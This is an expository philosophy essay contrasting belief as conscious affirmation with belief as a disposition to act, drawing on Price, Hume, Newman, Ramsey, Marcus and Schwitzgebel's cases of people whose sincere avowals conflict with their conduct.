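# Two senses of belief: conscious affirmation and the disposition to act

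## Two answers to the question of what a person believes

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. Beliefs in this sense include religious faith and tentative opinions, but also things people hardly ever think about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes among its examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers give two main answers to the question of what believing something is. One is that a person believes something if she consciously affirms it when it comes to mind. The other is that she believes it if she is disposed to act as if it were true. The two answers usually lead to the same conclusion about what a person believes, but they lead to different conclusions when someone sincerely affirms one thing and often acts as though the opposite were true.

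Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes two such people, both invented. Kaipeng has read the Stoics, ancient philosophers who persuaded him that death is not bad. He sincerely judges this to be true on many occasions, and he can recite arguments for it that he finds compelling. But he trembles on the battlefield, and only partly because of the prospect of pain. When a good person dies he is sorry, and not just for the people who will miss her. He takes steps to put off his own death, only partly out of duty.

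Schwitzgebel's remarks about pain and duty rule out two explanations of the conduct in the example. A man might tremble because he expects to be hurt, or look after himself because others rely on him, and still consistently hold that death itself is not bad. Without those explanations, his conduct fits the thought that death is bad.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has examined the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality convincing, and often argues for it heatedly. Yet when she looks over a new class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more when a black student makes it, although her black students make such comments as often as the others. The bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced of a black applicant's intelligence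 than of a white applicant's. She may know all this about herself. Sometimes she deliberately interprets black students' comments generously, but nobody can stay that vigilant all day.

On the affirmation account, believing a proposition is affirming it consciously or being disposed to do so when it comes to mind. Kaipeng therefore believes that death is not bad, and Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent. On the action account, believing a proposition is being disposed to act as if it were true, and it seems that they do not have these beliefs, or at least not fully. Both answers are useful in everyday life. As Schwitzgebel points out, someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate can simply say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising a friend on whether to take her class could fairly say that she doesn't.

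The British philosopher H. H. Price built his Gifford Lectures around this contrast, and in the *Introduction* he named the two sides the Occurrence Analysis and the Dispositional Analysis. He thought philosophers had mostly taken the Occurrence Analysis for granted until about a generation before he spoke, though Alexander Bain had formulated a simple version of the Dispositional Analysis in the nineteenth century. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) uses "intellectualism" for the view that sincere endorsement is enough, or nearly enough, for belief, and "pragmatism" for the view that a full believer must also live accordingly.

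### Propositions, events and dispositions

On either account, belief is an attitude to a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It is true or false, and sentences in different languages can express the same one, as "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" do. A propositional attitude is a person's stance towards a proposition, which we report with a verb and a "that" clause. If one farmer hopes that it will rain on Saturday, another fears that it will, and a third believes that it will, they have three different attitudes to the same proposition.

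Conscious affirmation is a mental event in which a person has a proposition in mind and takes it to be true, as when someone looks out of the window and thinks that it's raining. Philosophers also call it an occurrent judgement, or assent. In the Gifford Lectures' *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*, Price describes assent as a further attitude that a person takes towards a proposition she is already entertaining. She can entertain a proposition without taking sides, as a juror may do with "the defendant was at home that night" before hearing any evidence. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Jack Marley-Payne treats conscious judgement as the inner counterpart of assertion, since people affirm to themselves things that they are unwilling or unable to say to anyone else.

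A disposition is a tendency to do or undergo something in certain circumstances, and it can be present when nothing is happening. Salt is the usual example. Salt dissolving in a pan of water is an event, with a place and a time, but its solubility is not an event. Salt in an unopened packet is soluble, and would be even if it never went near water. In the Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price says that to ascribe a disposition to a thing is to make a series of conditional statements about it. A rubber band is elastic if it would return to roughly its old length when stretched and released, and to roughly its old shape when bent, which can be true of a band that sits in a drawer for years. Such statements can also be true of people. "She runs a six-minute mile" may be true of a woman who is asleep, though "she is running a six-minute mile" is then false.

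Events are not always brief, and dispositions are not always permanent. Price notes that a plum is good to eat only for the few days between ripening and rotting, and that sealing wax is sticky only while it is held in a candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards. Both properties are dispositions. So a belief could be a disposition and still last only a moment, like a motorist's belief that there is a pool of water on the road ahead, which ends when he realises that it is a mirage.

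A person has a standing belief even while she is asleep or thinking of something else. Price had long believed that the earth is roughly spherical, but he had very rarely found himself assenting to the proposition. On the affirmation account, as Price reports it, a standing belief is a disposition to have the conscious experience of assent. To say that he believed all those years that the earth is round is to say that he would have affirmed it if it had come to mind at any point. If believing were only the event of affirming, he would have stopped believing it each time he turned his mind to another topic, and all of us would lose most of our beliefs every night.

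Defenders of both accounts therefore explain what Juliet believes while she is asleep by citing one of her dispositions, but they disagree about which one. She is as firmly disposed as anybody to affirm that the races are equally intelligent, but her disposition to act as if this were true is patchy at best. It shows in what she argues for and is missing from much of what she does and expects.

The two accounts also disagree about whether believing is something a person does at a particular moment. On the affirmation account, a person who thinks "it's going to rain" and takes this to be true is believing it at that moment, in the primary sense of the word. On the dispositional view that Price contrasts with it, nothing a person does at a particular moment is believing. On this view, it makes sense to say that a man is looking anxiously at the clouds at 4.35 p.m., but not that he is then engaged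 in believing that it will rain. His thought that it will rain is a sign of the belief, as is his looking at the clouds.

### Lies, changes of mind and weakness of will

In a conflict case, a person sincerely affirms a proposition but acts in many ways as if it were false. People's words and actions also fail to match for many other reasons, most of them less puzzling.

The most obvious example is lying. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe that it is true. Juliet is plainly not lying when she defends racial equality, but the definition alone cannot establish this because it depends on what she believes. If the action account is right and her conduct shows a belief in inequality, then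 she is making a statement she believes to be false and wants her audience to accept it. The definition would then make her a liar, which is absurd.

A better test is what the person says to herself. Price observes that an ordinary liar speaks publicly as if a proposition were true and privately as if it were false, but Juliet tells herself the same thing she tells her colleagues. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that nobody can sincerely assert what she does not believe. On that view, calling Juliet sincere would already settle what she believes, so Schwitzgebel recommends using "sincere" in its everyday sense and leaving its connection with belief open. Juliet need not be deceiving herself either, since she and Kaipeng could each know exactly how they behave.

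Changes of mind are easier to set aside, because the person's thoughts and conduct are never at odds at any one time. Price got up one morning believing that it was Thursday and stopped believing it when he saw the newspaper at breakfast. Schwitzgebel objects to describing Juliet in this way, as an egalitarian in debates who loses her conviction in the classroom, because both sides of her can show at the same moment. When she grades an essay in which a black student argues for the intellectual equality of the races, she can undervalue the essay while agreeing with its conclusion. He adds that we can sensibly ask what Juliet believes about race while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race, and a list of what she thinks on particular occasions doesn't answer that question.

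Weakness of will is closer to the conflict cases. Philosophers use the phrase for acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement, as when someone judges that it is time to grade papers and stays on the couch. On Donald Davidson's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes, a person shows weakness of will when she does one thing intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. In the simple moral case, she affirms that an act is wrong and does it anyway.

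Much of what is odd about Kaipeng and Juliet does not meet the condition that the person acts intentionally, since Kaipeng does not choose to tremble and Juliet does not choose to be surprised. The judgements also differ in content. The person on the couch fails to do what she thinks she ought to do. Juliet's judgement is about how intelligent people are, and it conflicts with her expectations and other judgements, such as her opinion of a particular applicant, as well as with her choices. The person on the couch need not have any such conflicting expectations or judgements. She may feel guilty the whole evening and have no tendency to conclude that the papers can wait.

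The border is not sharp. Price describes a man who wants to catch the 4.45 train from Paddington, believes that it will leave on time, has plenty of time and the money for a taxi, and arrives five minutes late. His belief is about a timetable, not about right and wrong, yet Price finds the case somewhat like Aristotle's problem of weakness of will, and awkward for anybody who thinks that belief is just a disposition to act. Schwitzgebel suggests looking at how widely the lapse spreads. If someone gives way in many kinds of circumstance, and also makes inferences and judgements when she does so that seem to rest on what she disavows, her case begins to resemble Juliet's. Missing one train is not enough for that resemblance. Kaipeng is nearer to the border than Juliet is, because his proposition is itself a value judgement and some of his contrary conduct, such as the steps he takes to stay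 alive, is deliberate.

R. M. Hare denied that weakness of will in the full sense ever happens. He held that if a person can do what he says he ought to do but does not, he does not genuinely judge that he ought to. This view is close to the action account, but it covers only judgements about what to do. It faces the same objection, that people seem to act against judgements they really hold.

### Where the two answers agree

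What a person affirms and how they are disposed to act usually agree. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of everyday explanation, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. If asked whether there is beer in the fridge, she would say yes. In an example from Schwitzgebel, a colleague tells him that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department. He is at once ready to take his questions to John, put forms in John's box for signature, and look for John in the head's office. He affirms that John is the head, and his conduct changes to match almost immediately, apart from an occasional walk to the office in search of Georgia.

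Marley-Payne states the two connections as rules of thumb: we say what we believe to be true, and our beliefs guide our actions. He thinks nobody could reasonably dispute either in that form. But when philosophers turn both into strict conditions on belief, a person in a conflict case cannot meet both for the same proposition. So either some beliefs do not show in what people say and consciously judge, or some states that guide action are not beliefs.

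Ordinary cases cannot settle which account is right, because both lead to the same answer. A woman who says her car is in a certain car park, and walks there to fetch it, clearly believes that it is there. Schwitzgebel calls the remaining cases "antecedently open", meaning that the usual criteria for belief conflict and the facts permit more than one reasonable classification. He prefers to say that Juliet is somewhere in between believing and not believing.

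Another possibility is that "believe" has two senses, one for what a person affirms and one for what she is disposed to act on. Juliet would then believe in the equality of the races in one sense but not in the other. Some philosophers hold that such a split would involve a contradiction. Whether it does depends on how closely affirming a proposition is connected to acting on it.

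## Belief as conscious affirmation

In his 1960 Aberdeen lectures, which he later revised extensively, Price wanted to state the Occurrence Analysis as plausibly as he could because he thought many philosophers of his time rejected it out of hand. On this analysis, to affirm a proposition is to entertain it and assent to it, whether at once or after a week's thought.

### Entertaining and assenting

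In *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (I)*, Price's main example of entertaining a proposition is "There is a mouse in the bathroom". Someone who reads and understands this sentence knows what it would be like for it to be true, but she need not think it is true or have any way of checking. Most of us know what it would be like for it to have rained on Neptune three hours ago, but have no idea how to find out whether it did.

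Entertaining a proposition must involve more than this knowledge. The reader knew what a mouse in the bathroom would be like before she saw the sentence, and she will still know next week, but she entertains the proposition at a particular moment. Price finds other words for this event, such as "considering", too strong. If she considered the proposition, she would ask how the mouse got in and how to get it out, and nobody has time for that while listening to someone who speaks twenty sentences a minute. He instead describes entertaining as a felt readiness, though he doubts that any analysis can be complete. The reader is ready to follow up the consequences of there being a mouse, and to recognise the mouse if she sees it. He compares this to being poised to run, which is more than being able to run and less than running.

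In the next Gifford Lecture, Price divides assent into two elements, preference and confidence. In his example, he is on his way to give a lecture and wonders whether his watch is slow, so he looks at the clock in the corridor and makes up his mind. While he is wondering, he considers both that the watch is slow and that it isn't. To assent to one proposition is to reject the other, just as a motorist who drives on from a fork must take one road and leave the other. He may assent with great confidence or with very little.

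However, people take many things to be true without choosing between alternatives. Price discusses an example from John Cook Wilson, an earlier Oxford philosopher. A man sees a stranger in the street with the build, reddish hair and rolling gait of his friend Tom, and takes a liberty with him that only a friend would put up with. It hasn't occurred to the man that this might not be Tom, so he does not prefer one proposition to another. He has no particular degree of confidence either, but simply no doubt. On Price's analysis, then, he does not assent, yet surely he believes for a few seconds that he is looking at Tom. We take the liquid in a bath to be water in the same way. The affirmation account is more plausible if a person affirms a proposition whenever she consciously takes it to be true, whether or not she has weighed anything up.

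### What assent adds: Hume, Locke and Newman

David Hume asked how believing something differs from merely having it in mind, and Price explains Hume's answer in *Hume's Analysis of Belief*. If one person believes there is a dog outside the door and another doubts it, they must have the same thing in mind, or they would not be disagreeing. So the believer does not have an extra idea that the doubter lacks. Hume adds that we can combine ideas however we please, so if believing meant adding an idea, we could believe whatever we liked, which we can't. He concludes that the difference is in how the believer thinks of the dog. Her idea has a certain liveliness, force, solidity or steadiness, though Hume admits that none of these words is quite right. If two people read the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history, the second will have a livelier conception of the events. Price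 warns against taking "lively" to mean "vivid", since people can picture things vividly without believing in them.

Hume also proposed a cause. An idea becomes lively when the person perceives something that she has regularly experienced together with the thing she is thinking of. Someone in a basement who sees a pair of legs walking past the window believes there is a whole person above them. A looser association is not enough. Price once drove through Doncaster while a circus was passing along the main street. When he drove through again, he thought of the elephants but did not believe they were there.

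John Locke thought that people assent more or less firmly, on a scale from full assurance down to conjecture and distrust, and that they ought to assent in proportion to their evidence. In *Degrees of Assent*, Price suggests that one sign of the degree is how surprised the person would be to find she was wrong. For the lowest degree, we can look at how she would react if she were right. For example, someone who hears blackbirds sounding the alarm around a hawthorn bush at dusk may say that she wouldn't be altogether surprised if there were an owl in it. *Newman and the Ethics of Belief* groups Locke's rule with Hume's remark that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, and with W. K. Clifford's prohibition on believing anything on insufficient evidence.

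John Henry Newman, a theologian and later a cardinal, denied that assent has degrees. In *Assent considered as Unconditional*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he wrote that "there is no medium between assenting and not assenting". He observed that people go on assenting long after they have forgotten their reasons, and sometimes stop while the reasons still seem as strong as ever. They also admit that an argument is good without being moved by it. A mathematician may find no fault in a difficult new proof and still not assent to its conclusion until others have checked it. So the firmness of a person's assent does not simply match the strength of her case. When somebody seems to assent a little, Newman thought, she is either merely inclined to assent or is fully assenting to a different proposition, that the first one is probable.

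If assent has no degrees, nobody can follow Locke's rule of proportioning it to the evidence. Price thought that Newman's view would leave us in a miserable position, because we rarely have conclusive evidence and would have to choose between suspending judgement and committing ourselves without reserve. Yet a man who is fairly confident of a fine day tomorrow looks at maps, fills up his car and hunts for his field-glasses, knowing that it may rain. Newman can reply that the man assents fully to "it will probably be fine" and plans accordingly, so the example does not refute him. But this reply has the drawback of turning every hesitant belief, including a small child's hunch that her mother is at the door, into a belief about probability.

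The disagreement also matters for the definition of belief. If Newman is right, a person who has a proposition in mind either affirms it or does not, but if Locke is right, a defender of the affirmation account has to say how firmly a person must affirm a proposition to believe it. Many philosophers now measure confidence with credences, which are numbers from 0 to 1, and it is hard to say why belief should start at 0.9 rather than 0.8.

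### From the event to the standing belief

On the affirmation account, a person has a standing belief that *p* if she would affirm *p* were it to come to mind. Defenders of the Occurrence Analysis regard this sense of "believe" as secondary because it depends on the event of affirming. In the first of his Gifford Lectures, Price gives the example of a man who believes throughout January and February that Oxford will win the Boat Race.

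Both accounts treat a man's standing belief that Oxford will win a race as a disposition, but they differ over what counts as a manifestation of it. If he is an Oxford man, he may arrange to be in London on the day of the race. On the action account, these arrangements manifest his belief as much as thinking "Oxford will win" does, while on the affirmation account they are only a consequence of it.

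In *Belief as the Power to Judge* (2020), Nicholas Koziolek defends a distinction between exercising a power and the effects of exercising it. A fragile vase exercises its fragility, so to speak, when it breaks. If the water then ruins the carpet, that is an effect of the breaking, and nobody would define fragility as a tendency to ruin carpets. Koziolek thinks philosophers make the mistake of defining a power by such effects when they define the belief that it will rain as a disposition to carry an umbrella. They then have to add a disposition to wear a raincoat, another to get wet if one doesn't mind, and so on without end.

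Some philosophers would deny that a belief is a disposition exercised only when an occasion arises. According to Koziolek (2018), Matthew Boyle holds that a belief is an exercise of a person's rational capacities even when she is thinking of something else.

### What would bring the proposition to mind

The words "were *p* to come to mind" state a salience condition, and the account depends on how we read it. Paul Silva discusses a similar condition in *On Believing and Being Convinced*, although his view concerns relying on a proposition and not only affirming it. He thinks a belief is triggered when the person takes the proposition to be relevant. For example, he believes that the moon is not made of cheese, but he had no reason to think about this in the several days before he wrote about it.

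Silva imagines Sam, who looks into his wallet and sees only €10. This might seem relevant to Sam when his mother asks to borrow €5, when a shop assistant asks him for €9, when the thought just drifts into his mind, or when a juggler in a bear costume asks whether he has any money. To believe it, Sam must respond in the right way in a large enough proportion of such situations. Silva compares belief to love. Nobody would say that a man loves his spouse if he acted on her behalf only when he was well rested, had drunk two cocktails and thought that it was a leap year. Silva counts only situations in which the laws of nature and the way the person processes information stay the same, and in which the person's evidence seems to them at least as strong as it does now. This excludes a situation in which someone has conditioned Sam to treat smells as evidence about ancient history.

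Even with the same evidence, the setting can affect what a person affirms. Price remarks that it is hard in a snowstorm to believe that summer will come again, and that a traveller who flew home from Rome yesterday may find it hard to believe that she was there. Newman describes a man who inquires carefully into a charge and accepts that someone he has thought guilty for years is innocent, but who still relapses now and then into his old suspicions out of long prejudice. Newman says that such a man assents in act but not yet by habit. On a single occasion the man might affirm either guilt or innocence, so a defender of the affirmation account does better to ask what he would affirm across many occasions. She then has to allow that for a while there may be no clear answer.

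Wording can also affect what a person would affirm. In *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979), Saul Kripke imagines Pierre, who learns in France that London is pretty and says so in French, using the name "Londres". He then moves to an ugly part of London, picks up English from his neighbours, and never realises that this is the same city. He sincerely affirms "Londres est jolie" and sincerely denies "London is pretty". These sentences seem to express one proposition, so whether Pierre would affirm it depends on the language in which it comes to mind. A defender of the affirmation view can say that he believes it under one description and not under another, but must then include the description in the formula.

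Another difficulty is that asking the question can produce a new belief. A man reading alone in a silent house does not believe that somebody is talking to him. But if somebody asked him whether anyone was, he would say yes, so by the simple formula he believed it all along. Koziolek gives a more everyday example. He knows that he has to meet Eric on Friday, and all morning he knows that it is Friday, but he does not put the two together until lunchtime. If anyone had asked him at breakfast whether he had to meet Eric that day, he would presumably have worked it out at once.

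Robert Audi drew the relevant distinction in *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994). A person with a dispositional belief already has the belief and can retrieve it from memory. A person with a disposition to believe would form the belief if the question came up. Koziolek at breakfast has only the disposition to believe. An observer often cannot tell which one somebody has. If a woman says without hesitation that there are no giraffes on Mars, she may have thought of it before, or she may have inferred it when she heard the question. Koziolek suggests that people ignore the difference in everyday talk of belief because it rarely matters in practice.

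The affirmation account must therefore say, more strictly, that a person believes *p* if she would affirm it from memory rather than from a new inference or observation. Her answer when asked whether *p* is then evidence, though not conclusive, of what she believed beforehand.

### Conviction and judgement in recent versions

P. M. S. Hacker, in *Of the Ontology of Belief*, finds three main views of believing in the last two and a half centuries, which treat it as a special feeling, a mental state, or a disposition. The best-known recent versions of the affirmation account combine a feeling with a disposition. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defined the belief that *p* as a disposition normally to feel that *p* is true, and that its negation is false, when attending to the matter. Someone can have this disposition without being ready to speak, reason or act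 accordingly. Cohen assigned that readiness to acceptance, a decision to take a proposition as a premise. Like Hume, he thought that we cannot decide to have the feeling.

Declan Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced of it. His example of the feeling is from the American presidential election of November 2020. He doubted at first that Biden would win, grew more confident as the votes came in, and felt convinced a few days later. Conviction is not simply a high degree of confidence, and it need not follow any weighing of evidence, as when it suddenly occurs to someone that she has left her wallet at home.

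Smithies's main argument uses an invented character, Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl has almost no evidence for this, and the feeling doesn't affect the rest of his life. He isn't anxious and doesn't call the police. We would call Karl irrational, both because his evidence is so poor and because he does nothing about something so alarming. These criticisms make sense only for beliefs, since it isn't irrational to imagine an impostor without having evidence or calling the police. So Smithies concludes that Karl's feeling of conviction is a belief.

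The argument depends on the premise that any mental state subject to the rational standards for belief is a belief. A critic could say that conscious judgements are also subject to those standards but are not beliefs. Smithies calls the distinction between judgement and belief spurious, because he thinks judging is just one way of believing. A philosopher who thinks belief requires more than judgement will not accept this, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone not already close to Smithies's view.

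Koziolek defines the belief that *p* without appeal to the feeling, as the power to judge that *p*, and explains judging in terms of acquiring knowledge. In his example, a brown recluse spider crawls up the wall behind his computer while he is answering emails. It is in plain view and he knows what these spiders look like, but he may not notice it. If it moves suddenly and he does notice it, his judgement that there is a brown recluse on the wall turns his being in a position to know this into knowing it. In making the judgement, he both acquires and exercises the power to judge so, and he can exercise it again when he infers that he is in danger. Since a person can have a power without exercising it, this also explains how he could know everything he needed to know about his Friday meeting and still not draw the conclusion.

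### Animals, infants and unconscious beliefs

A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a car seems to believe that its owner is home. The dog could not believe anything if affirming required a sentence in the mind, but Price thought that people can also entertain propositions through images. Hume's theory extends to animals even more easily, because it requires only that something the dog perceives make an idea lively for it. Jonathan Leicester argues in *Belief: The Explanatory Power of Hume's Theory* (2020) that an updated version of this theory can explain how animals have beliefs and how those beliefs are useful to them. Other defenders may prefer to say that animals have something simpler than belief. Koziolek quotes Gareth Evans, who wanted to reserve the word "belief" for a more sophisticated state connected with judgement and reasons.

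Whether infants have beliefs in this sense depends on how much affirming involves. Price says that people have to learn, often painfully, to weigh alternatives. But he also reports the doctrine of "primitive credulity", found in Alexander Bain and Walter Bagehot, that people naturally accept any idea that comes to mind unless something prevents them. Bagehot thought that "in the first instance a child believes everything". If so, infants affirm a great deal and learn only later to hold back. Still, we cannot ask a baby or a dog what it feels convinced of, so we have to judge from what it does, which is the evidence that the action account treats as central.

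Unconscious beliefs are harder for the account to explain. A woman might refuse to lend her brother money, count the silver after his visits, and sincerely deny that he ever stole from her. It is natural to say that, deep down, she believes he did. Smithies thinks that a standing belief normally shows itself as a feeling of conviction, but that repression or self-deception can mask this disposition, much as packing material can keep a fragile glass from breaking. The reply is reasonable, but defenders have to use it sparingly. If contrary conduct were enough to show a masked disposition, they could say that Juliet has a masked conviction that the races are unequal, and the account would no longer have distinctive implications for her case. They need some reason to think that the woman would affirm that her brother stole from her if the repression ended, such as a later remark that she had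 known about the thefts all along.

The account has the opposite problem when someone sincerely affirms a proposition but shows no other sign of believing it. Some such people are no longer affirming anything. Newman noticed that we may suppose we still hold a belief until something makes us look, and then find that "our assent had become an assertion". Others do affirm the proposition. Schwitzgebel says he feels sincere inner assent when he reflects that most people are basically good at heart, but he does not think this settles whether he believes it.

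Smithies defends the affirmation account with three arguments about Juliet. She means what she says when she asserts that the races are equally intelligent, and people who mean what they say express their beliefs. She knows that the races are equally intelligent, and knowing something requires believing it. And her evidence makes it rational for her to believe it, so if her conviction is a rational response to that evidence, it is a belief. Schwitzgebel can answer that sincerity, knowledge and rationality may require only the right judgements, and the dispute again depends on whether judging is believing. Smithies also suggests why people say that Juliet doesn't believe in equality. "She doesn't believe it will rain" usually conveys that she believes it won't. Similarly, people who deny that Juliet believes in equality may be saying something false to convey the truth that many of her other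 beliefs conflict with this one.

Smithies then reverses the example. Julian feels convinced that his own race is superior, but he keeps this conviction so isolated that it never affects how he treats anyone. Smithies thinks we should criticise Julian for holding a racist belief against the evidence, and that we can't do this if we deny he has one. On the action account, it is hard to see how Julian could have this belief.

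## Belief as acting as if a proposition were true

Julian's conviction makes no difference to anything he does. This is a problem only for someone who thinks that belief and conduct are connected, as the Scottish philosopher and psychologist Alexander Bain did. Bain asked what a believer is ready to do, rather than what she experiences, as Hume had. In 1859 he wrote that belief "has no meaning except in reference to our actions".

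### From Bain to Marcus

Pascal Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, follows the idea from Bain to the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who heard of it at a discussion group called the Metaphysical Club. Peirce took a belief to be a habit, which a person can have without being conscious of it. He thought that beliefs differ from other habits because they are also active in the imagination. A man who always puts his left leg into his trousers first probably won't think of his left leg when he imagines getting dressed. But if he believes that fire is dangerous and imagines a fire breaking out beside him, he will also imagine jumping back. In 1904 Peirce also linked belief to truth, defining belief in a proposition as a settled habit of doing things that will get the believer what she wants only if the proposition is true.

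The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, did most to revive the idea. One of his examples is a chicken that stops eating a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Alice Morelli's *Habits and Dispositions in Frank Ramsey's Philosophy* (2025) discusses a human example from his manuscripts. Ramsey believed that the Cambridge Union was in Bridge Street, though he rarely had this thought explicitly. The belief showed when he wanted a book from the Union's library and headed that way without thinking.

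Richard Braithwaite, Ramsey's friend and editor, held in a paper of 1932–33 that to believe a proposition is to entertain it and to be disposed to act as if it were true. In his Gifford Lectures, Price explains why the disposition alone is not enough. Many people acted as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them long before anyone had the concept of a vitamin, but they could not have believed then that it was. Braithwaite also allowed that people sometimes have a feeling of belief when they entertain a proposition, though not when they are completely convinced of it. Price sets this concession aside to discuss a purer version of the account, in which a believer must have entertained the proposition at some time but need not do so when she acts on it.

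Mark Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, sets out the view of the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus. On her definition, a person believes that something is so if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Assenting to a sentence, whether aloud or inwardly, is one such act among many. Marcus argued that believing can't consist in assenting to a sentence, because animals and small children have beliefs and make choices. She also thought that a rational person's conduct must fit together as a whole, so someone who says that she loves her partner but treats her badly is irrational, even if she has made no logical mistake.

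Many philosophers accept a principle that ties belief more closely to speech. *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality* (Olsson, 2015) states it as the claim that a normal English speaker who sincerely and reflectively assents to a sentence believes what the sentence expresses. Marcus accepted this only with a restriction, because she denied that anyone can believe the impossible.

Richard thinks that Marcus's definition leaves out how the believer is in touch with the thing the belief is about. If John is looking at a steak and believes that it is tasty, he will be disposed to pick it up and eat it when he is hungry, but not if he has only heard about it on television. So his wants and circumstances don't settle how he will act on the belief. Similarly, how Kripke's Pierre acts towards London depends on which of its two names he has in mind. The action account therefore needs a clause about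 descriptions, just as the affirmation account does.

This addition also helps answer Hacker's objection that foxes act as if protein were nutritious, but it would be absurd to say that they believe it. A defender of Marcus can reply that a fox chooses food by smell and taste, and would eat something that smelled and tasted of rabbit even if it contained no protein.

### What conduct shows about belief

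The phrase "acting as if it were true" is less clear than it looks. Price believed that Vladivostok is a large town, but he would have done most of the same things if it had been a tiny village. We might say that he would act on the belief if it became relevant, but people don't always notice when a belief is relevant. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one because he takes it for a mushroom. He acts on both beliefs, and we need to know both to understand why he ate it.

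The usual formula therefore mentions a person's other beliefs as well as her desires:

*S* believes *p* if *S* is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy *S*'s desires if *p* and *S*'s other beliefs were true.

Robert Stalnaker gave a definition of this kind in 1984, and it applies correctly to the toadstool case. The man wants to eat well and do a good morning's work, and eating what is on his plate would satisfy those desires if toadstools were poisonous and this were a mushroom.

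The formula doesn't include how confident the person is, but we can add this with an example. Suppose that carrying an umbrella causes a woman 1 unit of inconvenience, getting wet causes her 5, and the umbrella would keep her completely dry. If she takes it, her inconvenience is 1 whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home, her inconvenience is 5 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, so with a credence in rain of *c* she should expect 5*c*. Taking the umbrella is better when 5*c* is greater than 1, that is, when *c* is above 0.2.

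Suppose a woman counts carrying an umbrella as a loss of 1 and getting wet as a loss of 5. She takes the umbrella, but when we ask her how likely rain is, she thinks about it and sincerely answers 0.05. At that credence, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected loss of only 0.25, a quarter of the loss from carrying it. She acts as if her credence were above 0.2, which conflicts with the 0.05 she affirms.

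Now suppose she is wearing a borrowed silk dress, and getting wet would cost her 25. The threshold is 1 divided by 25, or 0.04. At a credence of 0.05, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected cost of 1.25, so she is right to take it. Her action and her answer are the same as before, but they no longer conflict. What people do shows what they believe only if we know what they want, so somebody who watches her walk past with an umbrella can't tell which case this is without knowing what she has to lose.

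Taking a precaution doesn't always show that someone is less sure than he says. Price says that when he lends a valuable book, he may be quite sure, even in his own mind, that the borrower will return it, but he still writes his name and address on the flyleaf. He offers this as a case in which someone's actions cast doubt on what he says he believes. But writing a name and address takes a few seconds. If losing the book would be 500 times as bad as taking that trouble, a doubt of more than 0.002 is reason enough to do it, and someone with so small a doubt can fairly call himself quite sure.

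Desires can even reverse what an action shows about a belief. In another of Price's examples, a man says he believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture, smells something odd in the cellar, goes in and lights a match. He seems not to have believed it. But if he wanted to blow up the house for the insurance money, or because he disliked its architecture, lighting the match is evidence that he did believe it. He may also have had a heavy cold and not recognised the smell, or have lost his head. Price thinks the phrase "losing one's head" exists for people who believe something and fail to act on it because of fear or excitement.

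Juliet is harder to excuse. It is difficult to think of a desire she would satisfy by giving black students lower grades than they deserve, if the races were equally intelligent. She doesn't want to be unfair, and she isn't in a panic when she grades.

### The charge of circularity

In 1957 Roderick Chisholm objected that nobody can say what a believer would do without mentioning her other beliefs and her desires. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, illustrates the objection with Geronimo, who believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go and meet her only if he wants to pick her up and isn't too confused about how to get there. If we define his belief by what he would do, we have to mention his desires, and if we define his desires likewise, we have to mention his beliefs. Hacker similarly thinks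 that "acting as if *p*" can only mean acting as if one believed that *p*, which explains nothing.

The usual reply is to define beliefs and desires together. We look for a set of beliefs and a set of desires that jointly make sense of everything Geronimo is disposed to do, rather than working out his beliefs first and then his desires. Ramsey showed how this could work in a simple case, without assuming at the start that we know either what a person believes or how much she values things.

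Suppose that a woman prefers a theatre ticket to a book, and doesn't care in itself how a certain coin lands. We offer her a choice between two bets. One gives her the ticket for heads and the book for tails, and the other gives her the book for heads and the ticket for tails. If she doesn't mind which bet she has, she must think heads and tails equally likely, however much she prefers the ticket, so her credence in each is 0.5. We can now use the coin to measure what she wants. If she would just as soon have the book for certain as the ticket for heads and nothing for tails, the book is worth half as much to her as the ticket. We can call nothing 0, the book 1 and the ticket 2. In the same way we may find that a cup of coffee is worth 0.5 to her. If she would just as soon have the coffee for certain as the ticket if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.5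 divided by 2, or 0.25.

The method answers the objection that beliefs and desires can't both be inferred from choices, but only for someone whose choices are consistent and who neither likes nor dislikes gambling for its own sake. People in conflict cases may not choose consistently. Juliet might bet heavily on racial equality when discussing the research but bet against it when hiring an office manager. No single credence would then fit everything she does.

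Schwitzgebel replies to Chisholm differently. He agrees that we can't replace all talk about beliefs with talk about behaviour, but he isn't trying to. He wants to know when it is right to say that a particular person has a particular belief, and the answer can mention her other beliefs without being circular.

### Beliefs that don't show

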